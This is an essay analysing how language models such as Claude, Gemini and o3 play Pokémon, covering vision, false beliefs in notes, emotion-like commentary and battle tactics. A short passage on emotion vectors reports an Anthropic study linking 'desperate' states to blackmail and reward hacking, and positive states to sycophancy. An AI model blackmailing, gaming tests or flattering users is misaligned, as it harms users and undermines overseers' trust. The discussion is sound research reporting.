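The clearest improvement has been in vision. When Claude 3.7 was new, Bradshaw's friend showed several models a picture of the table with the three starting Pokémon. All of them had trouble locating the balls or identifying the one they had chosen, and sometimes a model took the wrong Pokémon. Opus 4.5 did this easily. It also generally recognized doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came into view.

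Opus 4.7 could see the trees that Cut removes, but didn't always realize that it could cut them. After enlarging the picture, it could tell which way the arrows in the Rocket Hideout pointed. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use its Card Key. It gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back.

Attention seems to have improved too. Opus 4.5 was especially likely to imagine an object it was looking for when it thought the object was nearby, and Opus 4.7 did this much less. Bradshaw's friend was unsure whether the improvement came from better attention or better vision, which would reduce imagined objects everywhere.

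The gains in spatial reasoning are smaller. Opus 4.5 treated trainer battles as random, although they start when the player walks in front of a trainer. Opus 4.7 could use this rule to avoid trainers it recognized on the screen, but it still walked into solid objects to test them.

Newer models also notice sooner that they are repeating themselves. Opus 4.5 got through Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon quickly, largely because it recognized failed attempts in its recent history and tried something else. But it didn't always search in a better place. One viewer complained that it could spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles that way.

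Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic says finished FireRed from screenshots alone, handled a similar problem better in Hu's shorter run. On the first road, it bumped into a ledge while heading north, then tried one square after another along it until it found the gap. It wrote down that the player can cross ledges only downward, and it had no more trouble with ledges in that run. It still retested walls it should have remembered, and in Crystal it failed to get past the first road even with a correct rule and an orderly search.

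More detailed graphics don't remove these problems. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) tested agents on a more recent Pokémon game. The agents repeatedly tried to walk into background scenery, ignored the edges of small objects in their way, and fixated on objects unrelated to the task.

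## False beliefs, invented goals and note-taking

Several of the longest stalls in the Pokémon runs involved a false belief, a wrong claim about the game that the model treated as fact and acted on over many steps. Misreading a screenshot usually leads to one bad move, but a model that also writes the mistake in its notes can lose days, because the harness keeps showing it the note long after the screenshot is gone.

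A false belief usually starts when the model misjudges something and states its guess in its reasoning. It then copies the guess into its notes, its goals or the next summary, mostly without noting any doubt. When the harness later clears the older conversation, it removes the evidence but leaves the copied guess. The model then treats the guess as established, plans around it, and interprets later events to fit it.

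| False belief | Model | Cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon is already finished | Claude 3.7 | At least eight deliberate blackouts | The critic noticed a loop |
| The way onto the S.S. Anne is up | Claude 3.7 | Added to days of searching | – |
| Items on the ground are worthless | Opus 4.5 | Just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co. | Claude picked up the key anyway |
| The bed is a staircase | o3 | Hundreds of actions | – |
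| The guard wants tea | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Many hours | – |
| No direction works | A small local model | More than 1,800 turns | The developer abandoned the run |

### The blackout strategy

The best-documented case comes from Claude 3.7's third public run. Mills, a blogger who followed the stream, described it during the run. Mills calls this the second run, but the events and the time spent in Mt. Moon match the third. Claude's new memory system held files on its strategy, progress and goals, and on the area it was exploring. When Claude finished an area, it could put that area's files away and open the ones for the next.

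Claude had gotten fairly far into Mt. Moon when its whole team fainted. The game moved Claude to the Pokémon Center on the near side of the cave, but Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side.

Mills saw no reason for this guess, but another viewer suggested one. The game calls the land on both sides of the cave Route 4, and Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City. Claude therefore could not tell from the place name alone which side it was on.

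Claude then added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, it also deleted all its notes on routes through the cave. Claude hadn't cleared the cave, so deleting the notes, which would otherwise have been sensible, removed directions it still needed. It also removed the record of an unfinished search that might have exposed the mistake.

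From then on, whenever Claude was in Mt. Moon, it assumed it had accidentally gone backward and tried to leave the way it had come. In its reasoning, it described a path from Route 4 to Route 3, then to a northern part of Route 4 and on to Cerulean as already "verified", although no such path exists.

When Claude couldn't find a quick way out, it decided to lose a battle on purpose, because a blackout would take it back to the Pokémon Center, which it thought was past the cave. It saved this plan in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and relied on that file more than any other. By the time Mills wrote about it, Claude had sacrificed its entire team at least eight times in a row. Another viewer noticed that it did this even when it was making good progress toward the real exit.

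Each blackout seemed to confirm the plan, because Claude woke up at the Pokémon Center as it had expected. It celebrated, searched the walls outside for the road to Cerulean, wandered back into the cave and lost on purpose again. The missing road was evidence that Claude was on the wrong side of Mt. Moon, but Claude assumed it just hadn't found the road yet. The critic kept telling it that it had definitely beaten Mt. Moon.

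One viewer thought there was basically zero chance Claude would ever question this. But the critic eventually recognized that Claude was in a loop, and Claude decided to go through the cave after all.

Some viewers called the deliberate losses misalignment, meaning the model was pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. Mills disagrees. The log supports Mills's view, since Claude was still trying to reach Cerulean and its plan made sense if the cave was behind it. Mills compares the behavior to greedy hill climbing, a search method that always takes the step that looks best at the moment. It can get stuck on a small hill next to a higher one, because every step from there leads down.

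Mills also concludes that more scaffolding, meaning more tools and memory around the model, won't solve the problem. The new memory system may have helped Claude explore, but it also preserved the blackout strategy. Claude's time in Mt. Moon fell only from 78 hours to 69, a difference that could easily be luck.

The old memory system had not prevented such loops either. A viewer reported that by the time an earlier run ended at Cerulean City's southern wall, the knowledge base contained almost nothing but false claims about Claude's progress and where it should go next.

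### Why the screen didn't correct the model

Looking at the screen should have corrected many of these errors. *Research Notes* describes several cases in which it didn't, most of them involving o3. Besides mistaking the bed for a staircase, o3 located the three starting Poké Balls two squares too far to the left. It then wandered around a narrow part of the laboratory for hundreds of actions, talking to the professor and the rival. At one point it picked up Charmander, which was not its intended choice. It also mistook something else for a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, which cost about $100.

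These mistakes could persist without being written in a notebook because they were still in o3's recent conversation. o3 was especially good at keeping track of its context, which was a handicap here. Claude 3.7 made the same kind of error but more often stopped and dismissed its earlier statements as nonsense. The experimenter thought this might be Claude's biggest advantage. Engadget likewise reported that Claude 3.7 would eventually try something else when its assumptions proved wrong, though this could take days, as it did in Mt. Moon.

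Each turn, the harness gave the models their location as text copied from the game's memory, but they often reasoned that the text must be wrong. On the public stream, Claude 3.7 decided that the Cerulean gym was the burgled house and that the game's memory was wrong. In the experimenter's own tests, only a stern warning to trust the location text absolutely stopped this. Without the text, the models freely made up a location, and one model once speculated that it had teleported four cities away.

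Knowing the game didn't reliably help either. All three models knew that Professor Oak first meets the player in the grass north of the starting town. Yet they often mistook an aide with glasses in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to trigger the meeting, even after talking to the aide more than once. *Research Notes* concludes that the models could not treat their own knowledge as more credible than random text in their context.

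### How a mistake becomes a goal

Claude 3.7 mistook another person in Cerulean City for Misty, the gym leader. It then concluded that it must have missed a step required to earn the badge. Talking to the other people in the gym would have solved the problem, but Claude had already marked that part of the task as done.

Much the same thing happened on the S.S. Anne, where the captain gives the player the HM for Cut. Claude mistook several passengers for the captain and talked to them for hours at a time, looking for a secret way to get the HM from them. It also mistook other passengers' small talk for instructions and repeatedly left the ship to follow them. In all these cases, Claude didn't get something it expected and invented a task to explain why.

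Claude's mistaken reminder to press up when boarding the ship came from a correct instruction to go "up the gangplank." Claude could have worked out what that figure of speech meant from the picture, but its note named a specific button, which was much less open to interpretation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's most time-consuming invented goal was to find Tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original Red and Blue. In those games, a thirsty guard accepts a drink from a vending machine, but in the remakes he wants Tea instead. Gemini decided at several points that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

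The idea came from a different version of the game, but it could last because it had entered Gemini's context. Google's researchers use the term "context poisoning" for when many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, contain misinformation about the state of the game. They found that this could take a very long time to undo and keep the model pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, Gemini planned to enter and leave a house so that a guard blocking the way might move.

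An error is harder to remove when it appears in several places. If Gemini corrects its primary goal but the summary still mentions the Tea, it may read the summary and set the same goal again. This can happen without a notebook, since Zhang's harness had no free-form notes at the time. Like Claude, Gemini sometimes blacked out on purpose instead of walking out of a place, according to Google's researchers, who attribute this to context poisoning as well.

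### Fifty thousand steps in Silph Co.

Among Claude models, Opus 4.5 had the strongest belief that items on the ground were worthless. Many of these items are optional, so the belief did little harm at first. But the Card Key, which the player needs in Silph Co., is an item on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building.

Opus 4.5 often failed to see items, although the harness put a small text label on people and items. It rarely noticed the Card Key, and when it did, it often dismissed the item as an unimportant person. A viewer added that the model was convinced that what it was looking for could not be on the ground, and walked past items without picking them up.

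These beliefs were hard to correct because they kept Claude from testing them. During the blackouts, it at least got results that it could have interpreted differently. In Silph Co., it would have had to pick up an item to learn that items could matter, and it saw no reason to. It kept rechecking the floors for weeks.

After many viewers had given up hope, Claude picked up the key on one of its trips, for no reason they could see. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* takes the run as evidence that "persistence does wonders", since a person with the same weaknesses would have quit long before. Persistence did help, but only because Claude's behavior varied slightly between trips. The same persistence could also keep a model repeating a hopeless plan, as in Mt. Moon.

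Finding the Card Key doesn't seem to have changed the belief. The next major obstacle was the Safari Zone, where the player has to pick up the Gold Teeth, another item on the ground, and trade them for the HM for Strength. Claude ignored the Gold Teeth, even though it had mentioned Strength earlier.

### How note-taking improved

Early Claude models wrote many notes but often recorded the wrong things. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its memory as a transcript, writing down what characters said instead of what mattered. In one file, it wrote that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillars, that only Weedle is poisonous, and that this was "crucial for future encounters and battles". These notes were accurate but didn't help the model leave the second town.

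Claude 3.7 took diligent notes but rarely seemed to reread them. Viewers would guess whether it was going to consult them, and which part. It also showed little sign of using anything older than the last few messages, even when its context held much more. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can’t beat Pokémon* quotes Hershey as saying that Claude had a hard time "really having a great sense of what it's tried so far". In Mt. Moon, Claude noted that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" that there was no way through an eastern wall, then tried the wall again whenever it saw it.

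Claude rarely reread its notes, yet a false one still trapped it, and its uneven reading probably made the trap worse. It used the blackout file to the exclusion of the others, so a correct note in another file couldn't help unless Claude opened it. The same false claim also reached Claude through its list of achievements and the critic.

Opus 4.5 was much better at writing and reading notes. According to Bradshaw's friend, it could give a passable impression of remembering the past 15 minutes or so. If it wrote down how it had done something, it could usually do it again. Its progress therefore depended more on the quality of its notes. The friend saw one wrong assumption in a note ruin progress for days, while a good note could make Claude play almost like a person. Two months later, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* still listed this dependence on notes among the model's main traits.

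In its file of lessons, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that where the player enters a maze of spinning tiles affects where they end up, so it should try every entrance. It also recorded a wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along a stretch of twenty squares and noted the step at which it had checked. Both notes are useful, but Claude 3.7 had been just as emphatic about its imaginary road to Cerulean, so strong wording is weak evidence that a note is right. The step number and the exact squares are more helpful because the model can use them to see what it tested.

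Even Opus 4.6 could misjudge which notes to keep. A viewer saw it delete the one on Victory Road's switches. *Research Notes* suggests that such mistakes happen because a model without direct memory has little sense of how long something took, so it may not realize that a puzzle's solution took days to find and is worth recording. Opus 4.6 may have seen only a short line about a tile, with nothing to show how much work was behind it.

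Anthropic also measured memory on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The models could summarize their past context when it got too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent no matter how much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent with the same setup. Some of the gain may come from better searching rather than memory. But Sonnet 4.5's flat result suggests that extra room does little for a model that is bad at selecting what to keep.

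In Hu's run of FireRed, Claude Fable 5 had to rewrite its whole page of notes to change anything, so it decided again at every update what was worth keeping. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that the model came up with its own headings for its team, items, milestones and critical points. Its note about ledges was still there after dozens of summaries.

False notes can also persist. In an earlier test on Hu's harness, a small model running on a local computer wrote, "All movement directions fail." It relied on that note instead of the live screen for the remaining 1,800-plus turns, until Hu had to abandon the run.

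### Repetition in long contexts

Keeping the full record avoids the loss of evidence that comes with summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat old actions once its record grew well past 100,000 tokens. Google's researchers distinguish between finding a fact in a long text, which Gemini did very well on benchmarks, and using a long text to reason through many steps.

Context length is probably not the only cause. Gemini's pathfinder still found routes with contexts that long. It had only one question to answer, while the main model's context held a long record of its own attempts, many of them failed. A language model writes by continuing the text it receives, so a history full of one action may make the model more likely to repeat it, even if it never worked.

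A viewer noticed something similar in Claude 3.7, which preferred places that its notes mentioned often. On one floor of Mt. Moon, it finally reached a ladder it had seldom visited, then decided to run back and check whether another ladder, which it had already seen hundreds of times, led anywhere. An explorer should favor unfamiliar places, but the places Claude had searched many times took up more space in its notes.

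Developers therefore have to choose between two risks. If the harness summarizes often, the context contains less of the model's repeated behavior, but each summary could lose the evidence while keeping the error. If it summarizes rarely, the evidence stays available but old behavior fills the context. For o3, *Research Notes* suggests a cruder option of erasing the whole context every 1,000 steps if the model hasn't left a location. This would probably have ended the confusion over the bed, but it would also have removed anything useful the model had learned there.

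### The comparison with amnesia

Bradshaw's friend compares Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life. The comparison explains why a single note can matter so much. It also fits the improvement from Claude 3.7 to Opus 4.5, since such a person would cope much better after learning to keep and consult a good notebook. One reader called the comparison extremely underrated and argued that the lack of long-term memory is one of the main reasons language models are more impressive than useful.

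But forgetting explains only part of what went wrong. o3 got stuck because it retained a mistake. Hu's small model relied on its note even though it had a current picture of the game every turn. A person with amnesia who reads that a door is locked can still try the handle, and would normally trust the result over the note.

The early runs also suggest that better memory alone would not have been enough. After Claude 3.7 got its new files, Bradshaw's friend wrote that "no amount of good memory system will save you" if you wrongly decide that you have reached a goal and delete everything about it. *Research Notes* also found memory less of a problem than expected, because summaries and a few notes solved most of it. The models' poor vision and weak sense of what was plausible seemed more serious. But those tests covered only the early game, where there is less to remember than in Silph Co.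 or the Cinnabar Mansion.

### When a critic helps

During the blackouts, Claude's critic first supported the false belief and later helped end the loop. A critic can see from the record of play that the same actions keep repeating, even if it doesn't know why they fail. It has much more trouble recognizing that "cleared Mt. Moon" is false when the notes list it as true and the player has deleted the evidence against it.

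The critic in *Research Notes* ran each time the harness summarized the conversation, with instructions to look for common kinds of failure. It was sometimes very good at getting the model out of simple loops, but it occasionally repeated a hallucination from the main conversation. The experimenter judged that it helped more than it hurt, but gave no counts.

Google's researchers trace some of Gemini's fixations to its critic. The critic's advice to the player could look like a second opinion, although the same model produced it from the same record.

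A reader of Mills's article proposed asking Claude about its plan in a nearly empty conversation, where the false notes couldn't influence the answer. Claude knows enough about Pokémon to reject many bad plans, and the harness could ask several times and take a majority vote. This might have worked for the blackout strategy, but the answer depends on what the question includes. If Claude had wrongly said it was past Mt. Moon and wanted to reach Cerulean, a fresh copy would probably have told it to keep going. To catch the error, the harness would have had to include the actual coordinates or the screenshot in the question.

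Research on other long tasks also supports checking what a model has recorded. *Beyond Memory* (2026) finds that having an agent write out its beliefs is not enough for reliable decisions. Its system, PoS, also checks those beliefs for consistency and tries to recover when the agent gets stuck on a false one, a problem the paper calls "belief trapping". PoS improved results across four benchmarks and three language models, though it used more tokens.

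After the small model's failure, Hu added a rule to the prompt that notes are "your own past guesses, not ground truth". If the model has noted that the game is frozen, it should read the screen from scratch and try one concrete action. Fable 5 played with this rule and didn't fail in the same way, but it is a much stronger model, and Hu didn't run it without the rule.

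## Panic and other emotion-like commentary

Some of what the models wrote while playing reads like emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as if it were panicking when its team was badly hurt. Claude complained that the game was broken, asked for a reset and wrote excitedly about ladders. Gemini's case has drawn the most attention because Google's researchers thought the model also reasoned worse while writing this way.

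### Gemini's panic

*Gemini 2.5* reports the finding in one paragraph of an appendix, under the heading "Agent Panic". It gives low team health and moves with few uses left as examples of triggers. Gemini's reasoning then repeatedly returned to the need to heal immediately or leave the dungeon, often with the move Dig or an Escape Rope, an item with the same effect.

Wanting to heal was often sensible, but a hurt team is rarely an emergency, because after a blackout the player only loses money and has to walk back. The repetition stood out, as did the decline in play that seemed to come with it. The one example of this decline is that Gemini completely stopped using its pathfinder for stretches of play. This was a serious lapse because a weak team in a maze needs a short way out more than a healthy one does.

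The researchers judged the decline by watching, calling it "qualitatively observable" and writing that the panic "appears to correlate" with it. They didn't report how many episodes occurred or compare how often Gemini used the pathfinder when panicked and when calm, so the size of the effect is unknown. It didn't prevent Gemini from finishing the game in both of its full runs.

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the pattern occurred often enough that viewers in the Twitch chat could tell when it was happening. This is some evidence that the pattern was real, since many of them had watched for a long time. But they could read Gemini's reasoning while watching it play, and a viewer who had already decided that Gemini was panicking would be quick to spot mistakes. A fairer check would have one person mark the alarmed passages from the text alone and another mark the errors from the button presses alone.

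Gemini didn't have the pathfinder until the Rocket Hideout in the first run, so it can only have forgotten the tool later in that run or in the second run. The part of the game after the Rocket Hideout has most of the long dungeons.

### Claude's complaints

The best-known case is probably a letter from June 2024, in which an early Claude that was stuck in a corner formally requested a reset. Hershey's project was still private, so only people at Anthropic could have acted on the request. Dexerto tells the story without giving Claude a motive. *On getting unstuck* says Claude "got so frustrated" that it wrote the letter. That version comes from a list of anecdotes that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote on request for the essay, almost two years after the event, so the frustration may have been added in the retelling.

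Asking for a reset was also a practical step. Claude couldn't restart the game itself, and someone who could might have read the letter.

During its second public run, Claude 3.7 complained that the game might be broken, but the game was fine and Claude needed to talk to Bill. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* lists this complaint among the useless behaviors Claude kept cycling through instead of trying anything new, along with walking in circles and entering the same buildings.

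Claude's complaint that the game was broken may reflect a belief more than a mood. Such a complaint can be true. Zhang's software, for example, had made it impossible for Gemini to walk out of the Cycling Road. Claude's complaint was false, and believing it was unhelpful because a player who blames the game has less reason to look for their own mistake.

One reader of Bradshaw's article thought that a six-year-old playing on a stream would do many of the same things, including complaining that the game was surely broken. The reader joked that children can also cry until their mother takes pity and helps. A child's distress brings help, but the Claude stream was set up so that nobody would help, and Claude's complaints therefore changed only its own context.

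Viewers of Claude 3.7 also discussed Vending-Bench, a benchmark that measures how coherent a model stays over a long task. Its results suggested that AI agents often fall into "meltdown" loops and can't recover. "Meltdown" fits what viewers saw in Mt. Moon, but Claude eventually got out of the cave.

### Claude's good humor

Claude usually sounded cheerful. Bradshaw called its "irrepressible good humor" charming. Mills noticed that Claude expressed a lot of excitement whenever it reached a ladder to another floor in Mt. Moon, although it kept covering the same ground.

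Claude's tone seems to have followed its beliefs about its progress rather than its actual progress. Claude even celebrated its deliberate blackouts, which it mistook for progress. A person would probably have stopped sounding pleased after the first day. Claude's cheerfulness most likely lasted because AI companies train their models to write in a friendly way.

If nobody concludes from Claude's friendly tone that it was happy in Mt. Moon, the same caution should apply to Gemini's panic. A friendly tone is the default for these models and needs little explanation, but Gemini's alarm needs more because it departed from the model's usual tone and came in particular situations.

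Viewers were not neutral either. They wrote songs about Claude's failures, and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that "we all wanted the AIs to win." *On getting unstuck* describes feeling sorry for Claude and being stuck for years in a game as a child. People who feel this way will easily see their own frustration in a log.

Viewers also used words for feelings to explain how the models played. One wrote that Claude models turned to Dig when they got "confused and desperate". Another thought that having to solve the Victory Road puzzles again might make Claude more impatient and lead it to dig its way out. This shorthand works well, and it describes nearly the same behavior as Gemini's urge to escape. The behavior can also be described without emotion, by saying that the model became more likely to leave after several failures. A reader of *On getting unstuck* doubted that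 the comparison with people was useful, because most small children don't have whatever problem held Claude back.

### Why the link doesn't show a cause

Suppose that Gemini really did play worse whenever it wrote in this alarmed way. Several explanations would produce the same log:

- The situation causes both. A team is usually weakest after a long stretch in a hard dungeon, far from a Pokémon Center, and Gemini would be likely to get lost there anyway.
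- Poor play causes the alarm. Gemini forgets the pathfinder, wanders, meets more wild Pokémon, loses health and only then starts writing about healing.
- The alarmed text causes the poor play. Gemini already tended to repeat what filled its context, and page after page about healing contains little that would prompt it to call a tool.
- Something inside the model causes both the text and the poor play.

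Some of the missing pathfinder calls may not have been mistakes, since a player who plans to leave with an Escape Rope doesn't need a route. This can't explain long stretches of walking without the pathfinder.

The existing logs could help show whether alarmed wording makes Gemini stop calling the pathfinder. If Gemini usually stopped before the first alarmed sentence, that sentence wasn't the cause. A developer could test this more directly by saving the game when the team is nearly beaten and restarting from there many times. The model would get its own recent reasoning in half of the attempts and a calm rewrite with the same facts in the other half. If it used the pathfinder more often after the rewrite, the wording was causing some of the harm. Healing the team while leaving the alarmed text in place would show how much the situation matters. Each attempt would need perhaps a few dozen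 turns, so the whole test would be much shorter than a full run.

### Imitation, internal state or feeling

Such a test could show that panicked text makes Gemini play worse, but not what the panic is. Each of the three main interpretations needs different evidence.

The most modest explanation is that Gemini imitates people. It learned from human writing, in which players with one badly hurt Pokémon left tend to sound worried, and it continues a description of that situation in the same style. NDTV's *Google's AI chatbot panics when playing video game meant for children* takes a similar view, saying that AI models don't experience emotions as humans do, but that their actions mimic the poor, hasty decisions of a person under stress.

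On this view, Gemini might be imitating only how a panicked player writes, or also how one makes decisions. Telling it to write like a calm expert would help distinguish these possibilities. If the alarmed language disappeared but Gemini still forgot to use the pathfinder, the panic was mostly a matter of style. If its play also improved, the imitation had extended to its decisions.

The second reading is that low health puts the model in an internal state that affects many of its decisions for a while. Fear does this in animals, but the claim is only about the state's effects, not whether it feels like anything. To support it, researchers would have to find the state in the network's activity and show that it appears when the alarm begins. The state should also predict the missing pathfinder calls better than the team's health alone. Most importantly, Gemini's play should change when researchers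 strengthen or weaken the state.

The third reading is that Gemini feels something. Evidence of an internal state would be relevant but not enough, because a state can steer behavior without being felt. The claim would also need a convincing theory of which systems have experiences, and there is no agreement on one. The play logs therefore support neither NDTV's flat denial nor a flat assertion. Google's researchers wrote, more carefully, that these situations cause the model to "simulate" panic.

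Gemini's written reasoning is not evidence for one of these readings over another, because it would be the same under each. A model trained on many descriptions of fear can write a convincing one whatever is happening inside it. Asking the model how it feels only produces more text with the same problem. Hu's caution about taking a model's account of its own thinking at face value applies at least as much to feelings as to plans.

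Models can also make the same decision in different tones. Claude 3.7 wrote that it should run from a Zubat "to conserve resources", which sounds businesslike. Gemini could have made the same choice in a tone of alarm, with the same button presses and the same result.

### Emotion vectors

Research on the internal workings of language models has produced better evidence for the second reading, though not from Pokémon. A model processes text in dozens of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a concept such as desperation or calm. Researchers can measure how active the vector is. They can also "steer" the model by adding the vector to its activity or subtracting it, to see whether the model's behavior changes.

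*When emotion descriptors fail* describes *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study that steered a model's emotion vectors. Steering is an intervention, so it can show that a state affects behavior, which watching Gemini's stream cannot. *The geometry of yes* reports that the study linked intense negative vectors such as "desperate" to blackmail and to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The study also linked positive vectors such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

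The desperation vector became active in situations where desperation would be relevant. It narrowed the range of actions the model took and favored extreme ones. This looks much like Gemini's fixation on Dig, which makes an internal state a plausible explanation for its panic. But blackmail in a test scenario is very different from forgetting to use a pathfinder, and Anthropic was studying its own model, not Google's.

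The study also makes it harder to treat imitation and internal states as competing explanations for emotion-like commentary. The vectors came from training on human writing, and the same vector became active whether the situation was a fictional character's, a user's or the model's own. A model may therefore use much of the same internal processing to portray a desperate person and to act like one. This overlap is weak evidence that models have feelings, since few people would say that a model feels desperate whenever it reads about a desperate character.

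Steering also has side effects. *The geometry of yes* notes that suppressing the positive vectors made the model less sycophantic but also harsher. Reducing whatever drives Gemini's panic might help it remember to use the pathfinder but also make it wait too long to heal.

Two other studies are less directly relevant. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang and colleagues mapped the parts of a network that produce emotional expression in its output, so their findings are more relevant to Claude's wording than to its decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2026 that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, which is a reason not to assume that Claude's good humor was harmless. But they studied lasting changes from training rather than a passing state, and nobody has shown that Claude's good humor delayed its exit from Mt. Moon.

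Outside researchers can't test Gemini 2.5 Pro directly because that would require access to its internal activity, which only Google has. They could instead put a model with public weights in a similar harness, check that it shows the same pattern, and then steer it during play.

### Panic as a warning sign

Panicked text could be useful to a developer even if nobody knows what causes it. If it reliably comes before poor play, whether or not it causes that play, the harness could detect repeated demands to heal and remind the model of the pathfinder.

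Telling the model to stay calm is riskier. If the instruction changed only Gemini's wording, it would keep making the same mistakes, and the developer would lose the panicked commentary as a warning sign.

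## Battles and team management

Language models have much less trouble with battles than with caves. In the public runs, trainers before the Elite Four seldom delayed a model for long. Researchers have also tested models in battles alone, over hundreds or thousands of short games. These tests reveal tactical weaknesses that a full run can hide, because a player in a full run can make up for poor tactics by raising its Pokémon to higher levels.

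### A turn of battle

Each turn, both trainers choose an action without knowing the other's choice. Switches happen before attacks, so a Pokémon that comes in takes whatever attack the opponent chose. If both sides attack, the faster Pokémon goes first.

Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, give the formula for an attack's damage:

damage = ((2/5 × level + 2) × power × attack ÷ defense ÷ 50 + 2) × modifiers

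The type matchup is one of the modifiers. It doubles the damage, halves it, leaves it unchanged or reduces it to zero.

Suppose the player's fire Pokémon faces a water Pokémon. Both are at level 20, all attack and defense values are equal, and every move has a power of 40. Before type effects, each attack does 10 points of damage. The water attack does 20 to the fire Pokémon, which does only 5 in return. If the player switches to a grass Pokémon, it takes 5 points as it comes in and can do 20 on the next turn. The player gives up one attack to switch but reverses the matchup. The switch can still fail if the opponent expects it and switches too.

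### Why battles suit language models

In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the games researcher Julian Togelius says the first difficulty for a language model playing a game is understanding the pixels. Battles mostly avoid this difficulty. Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) point out in *POKÉLLMON* that software can translate a battle's state into text without losing information. The model then picks from at most nine actions: four moves and five switches.

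In a battle, the game shows the result of each action in text, such as that an attack was "super effective", whereas a wrong turn in a cave may look like progress for hours. A battle also usually ends within minutes, and the model can keep all of it in its context window.

### One strong Pokémon

Preparing a team takes much longer than fighting a battle, and the models were worse at it. They often trained one Pokémon far more than the others. GPT-5 relied mostly on one strong Pokémon to finish Red, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one strong Pokémon when it reached the Elite Four in its second run.

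Relying on one strong Pokémon is self-reinforcing because Pokémon gain experience by fighting. The strongest one wins, grows stronger and becomes the safest choice for the next battle. Using a weaker one risks a loss now for a benefit that may come days later.

Relying on one Pokémon can be a reasonable strategy. Human speedrunners do it in Red because it saves training time, and GPT-5 finished quickly while doing it. But the whole team then depends on one member, which may faint or meet an opponent with a type advantage.

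A player can train a weak Pokémon on the way to the next town by putting it first in the team and swapping it out when a battle starts, since it still earns a share of the experience. Models tended to miss opportunities like this. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* lists poor long-term planning among that model's lasting weaknesses, and viewers had criticized it for skipping easy actions that would soon have helped. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 3 Pro also tended to do one task at a time. It often recognized that it should reorder its team but didn't do so until it was already in a battle.

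Gemini 2.5 Pro spent too long training its Pokémon in Crystal. The extra levels made its battles safer, but it still had trouble with strategy.

### The Elite Four and the Champion

The last five battles test the whole team because the player can't visit a Pokémon Center between them and can heal only with items and a few moves. A player who loses has to start again with the first opponent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro needed seven attempts in its second run of Blue. One follower of the stream noted that its Pokémon had a smaller level advantage over opponents than in the first run, and described several mistakes. Gemini didn't buy proper healing items, partly because it treated Full Heal as an item that restores health. Despite its name, Full Heal only cures conditions such as poison. In one attempt, when the Champion was down to his last Pokémon, Gemini didn't use the items it had to revive its only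 strong team member, although it had used the same items earlier.

Much of the time lost to defeats went to navigation. After some defeats, Gemini spent many hours solving the Victory Road puzzles again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four.

Claude Opus 4.7 recovered better. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought healing items and revives, and in the winning battle it revived its Ivysaur. This preparation was sensible, but the Ivysaur suggests an uneven team. Ivysaur normally evolves at level 32, and the Champion's Pokémon are around level 60, so Claude had either undertrained it or stopped it from evolving.

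Gemini 3 Pro showed the clearest tactical play in a public run when it finished Crystal without losing a battle. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the model calculated damage, accounting for the weather and the opponent's stats. It also estimated the opponent's remaining health from the screen, because the harness didn't provide it, and saved its own health for later members of the Elite Four. High levels could explain the unbeaten record, but not these calculations.

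### Type errors and panic switching

The first widely known experiment, PokéLLMon, predates the streams. Hu and colleagues used Pokémon Showdown, a simulator where people play battles without the rest of the game. They gave each side six random Pokémon, so levels and long training did not matter.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 about all 324 combinations of attacking and defending types. They report 84 percent accuracy, but the counts in their table give 262 correct answers, or 81 percent. Answering "normal damage" every time would have scored 63 percent. GPT-4 recognized only 32 of the 61 combinations in which an attack does half damage.

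It then won just 26 of 100 battles against a bot that follows fixed rules. Human players beat the same bot about 60 percent of the time. In a battle, a model has to compare many types at once, and GPT-4 sometimes got a matchup backward or repeated an attack that had no effect. The researchers improved its results by giving it more information:

| Setup for GPT-4 | Wins against the bot |
|---|---|
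| Description of the battle | 26% |
| The same, with feedback on earlier turns | 36% |
| Feedback, type matchups and move descriptions | 58% |
| All of this, with written reasoning before each choice | 54% |
| All of this, with a majority vote among three answers | 64% |

Stating the type matchups helped most, raising the win rate from 36 to 55 percent by itself. GPT-4 already knew most of them, so the gain probably came from not having to work them out correctly every turn. *Porimon* (2026) adds a damage calculator and lessons from past battles to PokéLLMon, and similarly concludes from tournaments totaling 15,000 battles that precise information matters.

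When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it often focused on how dangerous the opponent was and switched Pokémon several turns in a row. In one battle, three such switches gave the opponent time to quadruple its attack and defeat the whole team. The researchers call this "panic switching". Of GPT-4's switches, 10.8 percent came directly after another switch with written reasoning, compared with 6.2 percent without written reasoning and 2.0 percent with the vote.

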